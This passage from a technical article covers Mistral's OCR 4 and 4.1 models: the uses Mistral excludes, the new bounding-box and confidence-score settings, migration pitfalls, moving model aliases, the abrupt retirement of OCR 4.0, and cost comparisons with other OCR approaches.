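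The clerk can use the boxes to catch them. The program cuts out the supposed signatures from the other 917 contracts and shows 30 at a time, so the clerk looks through 31 screens. An empty line or a stamp should stand out among the signatures. Because a signature is easy to judge at a glance, the company can check every contract instead of relying on a threshold. The clerk would still have to open the contract to see whether the right person signed in the right place.

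### Uses that Mistral rules out

Mistral AI describes OCR 4 as "a document-understanding model, not a decision-maker" and lists uses for which it is not intended:

- medical diagnosis
- legal advice or judgment
- high-stakes financial decisions
- safety-critical systems
- real-time or latency-sensitive processing
- inputs that aren't documents, such as raw audio and video

The same launch post recommends OCR 4 for filling in forms, processing invoices and checking compliance, especially in law, finance and healthcare. These uses don't conflict with the exclusions if a person or another system makes the decision. For example, OCR 4 can copy a blood test result into a patient's record, but a doctor should decide what the result means. A misplaced decimal point could still affect the diagnosis, so someone should check the copied value against the scan.

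Whether paying invoices is "high-stakes" is harder to decide, because Mistral doesn't define the term. A company could require a person to approve every payment above $5,000, whatever the confidence scores. But if OCR 4 reads 12,840.00 as 1,284.00, the invoice falls below the limit and no longer requires approval. The company should also apply the limit to the amount on the purchase order, which doesn't depend on the OCR.

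The exclusion of real-time processing fits poorly with Microsoft's sales pitch. Microsoft writes that the new response format supports streaming, so AI agents can begin "acting before the full document finishes parsing". An early start does little harm when an agent is citing a passage, but an agent that pays an invoice after reading the first page could miss a credit note on the third.

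## What must an existing program change to use these outputs?

A program written for OCR 3 needs a new model name, a setting for blocks and a setting for confidence scores to get everything OCR 4.1 can return. It may also need a newer version of Mistral's Python client. Code that reads the Markdown can stay as it is, because the blocks come in a separate list. Each page costs twice as much as with OCR 3. An outdated model name can leave the list of blocks empty without causing an error.

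### The request and the response

Bounding boxes and block types are optional, just like the scores, although Mistral AI promised them with every request in its launch post. In the documentation from Mistral AI, `include_blocks` turns on the boxes and types, and `confidence_scores_granularity` the scores. This Python request asks for both:

```python
import os
from mistralai.client import Mistral

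client = Mistral(api_key=os.environ["MISTRAL_API_KEY"])

response = client.ocr.process(
    model="mistral-ocr-4-1",
    document={"type": "document_url", "document_url": invoice_url},
    include_blocks=True,
    confidence_scores_granularity="block",
)
```

For the furniture invoice with the coffee stain, the response might look like this. The scores are invented, and most of the response is left out:

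```json
{
  "pages": [{
    "index": 0,
    "markdown": "# Invoice 2047 ...",
    "dimensions": {"dpi": 200, "height": 2200, "width": 1700},
    "blocks": [{
      "type": "table",
      "top_left_x": 150, "top_left_y": 900,
      "bottom_right_x": 1550, "bottom_right_y": 1500,
      "content": "...",
      "confidence_scores": {
        "average_content_confidence_score": 0.98,
        "minimum_content_confidence_score": 0.61,
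        "block_type_confidence_score": 0.99
      }
    }]
  }],
  "model": "mistral-ocr-4-1"
}
```

The same request for OCR 3 would have the model name `mistral-ocr-2512` and end after the document. The results depend on how a program combines the two new settings:

| `include_blocks` | `confidence_scores_granularity` | Boxes and types | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not set | Not set | No | None |
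| `True` | Not set | Yes | None |
| Not set | `"block"` | No | Page only |
| `True` | `"block"` | Yes | Page and block |
| `True` | `"word"` | Yes | Page and word |

The Markdown is still in the same field, but a new model may format it differently, for example with different heading levels. Code that searches the Markdown for headings or table rows needs testing on real documents before the switch.

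### An empty list instead of an error

Models before OCR 4 accept `include_blocks` and return an empty list, so a company that updates its code but leaves `mistral-ocr-2512` in a settings file gets no error.

The damage depends on what the program does with the blocks. A program that looks for missing signatures would list every contract as unsigned, and someone would soon notice. A program that sends blocks with low scores to a clerk would find no blocks at all, so it would send nothing to the clerk and pay every invoice. A short check prevents this:

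```python
for page in response.pages:
    if page.markdown.strip() and not page.blocks:
        raise RuntimeError(f"Page {page.index} has text but no blocks")
```

The check also catches a request without `include_blocks`. Blank pages should pass because they have no Markdown.

A misspelled setting is less dangerous because the API should reject it. Mistral AI announced in January 2024 that unsupported parameters would be rejected with the message "Extra inputs are not permitted". The correctly spelled `include_blocks` passes this check whichever OCR model the request names.

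### Which version of the Python client?

Mistral's examples for blocks and confidence scores use version 2 of the Python client, and Mistral warns that version 1 doesn't support one of its PDF examples.

Mistral added `include_blocks` to the service on June 23, so some version 2 releases of the client are too old for it. The setting probably needs a release later than 2.4.13, which was the newest around June 20. The simplest solution is to install the newest release and run `help(client.ocr.process)` to see which settings it accepts. An older client would normally stop with an error about an unexpected argument, so this problem is easier to notice than an outdated model name.

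Programs moving from version 1 to version 2 of Mistral's Python client have to import it from `mistralai.client` instead of `mistralai`. The release notes reproduced by NewReleases also list 42 renamed request and response types, though a small OCR program may not use any of them. The client requires Python 3.10 or later. Programs that send HTTP requests directly, without the client, need none of these changes.

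According to its release notes, version 2 of the client no longer crashes when the service returns an unknown value, which helps programs that use block types. If Mistral added a `footnote` type, for instance, the client should pass it on, but the user's own code would still need a rule for it.

### Model names that move

Some of Mistral's model names always refer to the same version, while others move to a new version when Mistral releases one:

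| Name in the request | From June 23 | From July 16 | After September 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mistral-ocr-2512` | OCR 3 | OCR 3 | OCR 3 |
| `mistral-ocr-4-0` | OCR 4.0 | OCR 4.0 | Error, if Mistral kept to its schedule |
| `mistral-ocr-4-1` | Not available | OCR 4.1 | OCR 4.1 |
| `mistral-ocr-4` | Probably OCR 4.0 | OCR 4.1 | OCR 4.1 |
| `mistral-ocr-latest` | OCR 4.0 | OCR 4.1 | OCR 4.1 |

In Mistral's documentation, the request for the Palo Alto parking permit uses `mistral-ocr-latest`, but the response shown below it came from OCR 2. Anyone who runs the same code today gets OCR 4.1.

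Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* warns that a name like `mistral-ocr-latest` can change a program's behavior and price without notice. A program that used this name to run OCR 3 began to cost twice as much on June 23, even if its code stayed the same. The model behind the name changed again on July 16, so any confidence threshold set for 4.0 needed retesting.

The July switch also conflicts with Mistral AI's current policy. Only generally available models may have a name ending in `-latest`, but the company still labeled OCR 4.1 a public preview on its model card. The policy also allows Mistral to update a preview without notice, so even a program that named `mistral-ocr-4-1` exactly may not have used the same model throughout the preview. A company that set its thresholds before 4.1 became generally available on August 31 should check them again.

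The exact name `mistral-ocr-4-1` is the safest choice for a program with thresholds, because Mistral promises not to update generally available models silently. But the program will stop working when Mistral retires that version, because requests for a retired model fail with a 404 (not found) error.

### One day's notice for OCR 4.0

Mistral announced in its changelog on September 29 that it would retire OCR 4.0 the next day, 99 days after the model's release. The model card, *OCR 4.0*, also lists September 29 as the start of the deprecation period, which runs from the announcement to the retirement.

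Mistral promises much more time in its lifecycle policy. A generally available model gets six months' notice, which would have kept 4.0 running until late March 2027, and even a preview gets one month. In the same changelog entry, Mistral gave users of GLM 5.2, another company's model, until October 31. The changelog has no earlier notice for 4.0, though Mistral may have warned OCR customers privately.

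One day is too little time to check a thousand words by hand and set a new threshold. Companies that followed the changelog had more time, since they could test 4.1 as a preview from July 16 and in its final form from August 31. Companies should start testing the next version when Mistral releases it, without waiting for a retirement notice. A program should also handle the 404 error, for example by switching to `mistral-ocr-latest` and sending every page to a clerk until someone has tested the scores.

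### Do Microsoft and Amazon follow the same dates?

OCR 4 is also available through Microsoft Foundry and Amazon SageMaker, two platforms where companies can run AI models. Mistral's lifecycle policy covers only Mistral's own API, so the September 30 date doesn't automatically apply to either.

Microsoft publishes a separate retirement schedule for models in Foundry. Its rules also cover models from partner companies, with slightly different notice periods depending on where a model comes from. A company that uses OCR 4.0 in Foundry should go by Microsoft's schedule. For SageMaker, neither the launch post nor the lifecycle policy gives a retirement date, so customers have to ask Amazon.

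The platforms can also differ in which settings they accept, as Azure did with confidence scores in May. Before moving a program to one of them, it's worth sending a single test page with both new settings.

### What OCR 4 costs

The price of plain OCR has doubled twice since OCR 2:

| Version | OCR, per 1,000 pages | With annotations, per 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| OCR 2 | $1 | $3 |
| OCR 3 | $2 | $3 |
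| OCR 4.0 and 4.1 | $4 | $5 |

The OCR 2 prices come from an older Mistral AI model card, and the OCR 3 prices come from that model's card, *OCR 3*. Mistral's *Pricing* still listed OCR 4.1 at $4 and $5 at the end of August, and the September changelog confirmed that 4.1 costs the same as 4.0. The price list also includes an enterprise service with regional data processing and premium support, which costs 75% more on some products. If OCR is one of them, 1,000 pages cost $7.

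Programs that can wait for results, such as those that process archives, can send pages in batches at half price. OCR 4 then costs $2 per 1,000 pages, the same as OCR 3 without batches. Since January 2026, a program can create a batch job without uploading a file first, which makes switching to batches a little easier.

A company that wants boxes for documents it has already read with OCR 3 must process them again with OCR 4, because the old results don't include text positions. Reprocessing a million pages costs $4,000, or $2,000 in batches. It may be cheaper to reprocess a document only when someone needs to see the source of an answer.

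### Is a separate layout step cheaper?

On launch day, a Hacker News commenter found "little on differences other than bounding boxes and double the price" compared with OCR 3, and pointed out that Mistral had used different benchmarks for the older model. The complaint has some merit. Mistral included OCR 3 in its comparison, but the text of the launch post doesn't give its score or show how much accuracy improved.

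A company could keep OCR 3 and find the blocks with a free layout detector such as PP-DocLayoutV3. This saves money only if running the detector costs less than $2 per 1,000 pages, the price difference between OCR 3 and OCR 4. On a graphics processor rented for $1 an hour, the detector would have to process more than 500 pages an hour, or about one every seven seconds. Layout detectors are usually much faster than that.

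Connecting the boxes to the text is harder, because OCR 3 doesn't give the position of its words. The program could cut out each block and send it to OCR 3 as a separate image. But the furniture invoice has four blocks with printed text, so if Mistral charges for each image as a page, this would cost $8 per 1,000 invoices, twice the price of OCR 4.

Another way is to get word positions from a second OCR service and match the two texts. Another commenter called OCR 4 "way too expensive" because Google's Vision OCR costs $1.50 per 1,000 pages. At that price, OCR 3 and Google together cost $3.50 per 1,000 pages, 50 cents less than OCR 4. In batches, OCR 3 would cost $1 with Mistral AI's general batch discount, bringing the total to $2.50, compared with $2 for OCR 4.

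Someone also has to write and test the matching program. Suppose this takes 40 hours at $75 an hour, or $3,000. Even if the extra step cost nothing to run, it would save $2 per 1,000 pages, so the company would have to process 1.5 million pages to recover the $3,000. A company with 10,000 invoice pages a year would pay $20 a year more for OCR 4.

For millions of pages, replacing Mistral's service may save more money than adding to OCR 3. A third commenter had run the small "flash" version of the open model Infinity-Parser2 on thousands of pages "for pennies". The larger Pro version scored slightly higher than OCR 4.1 in LlamaIndex's test of locating content. But a user who had digitized handwritten forms with Mistral OCR called its price "amazing".

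A company whose program needs only Markdown has little reason to pay for boxes. OCR 3 is still generally available at $2, and it probably returns page and word scores too. The company should compare the two models on its own documents, because if OCR 4 reads them more accurately, it could be worth the extra $2 even without the boxes.
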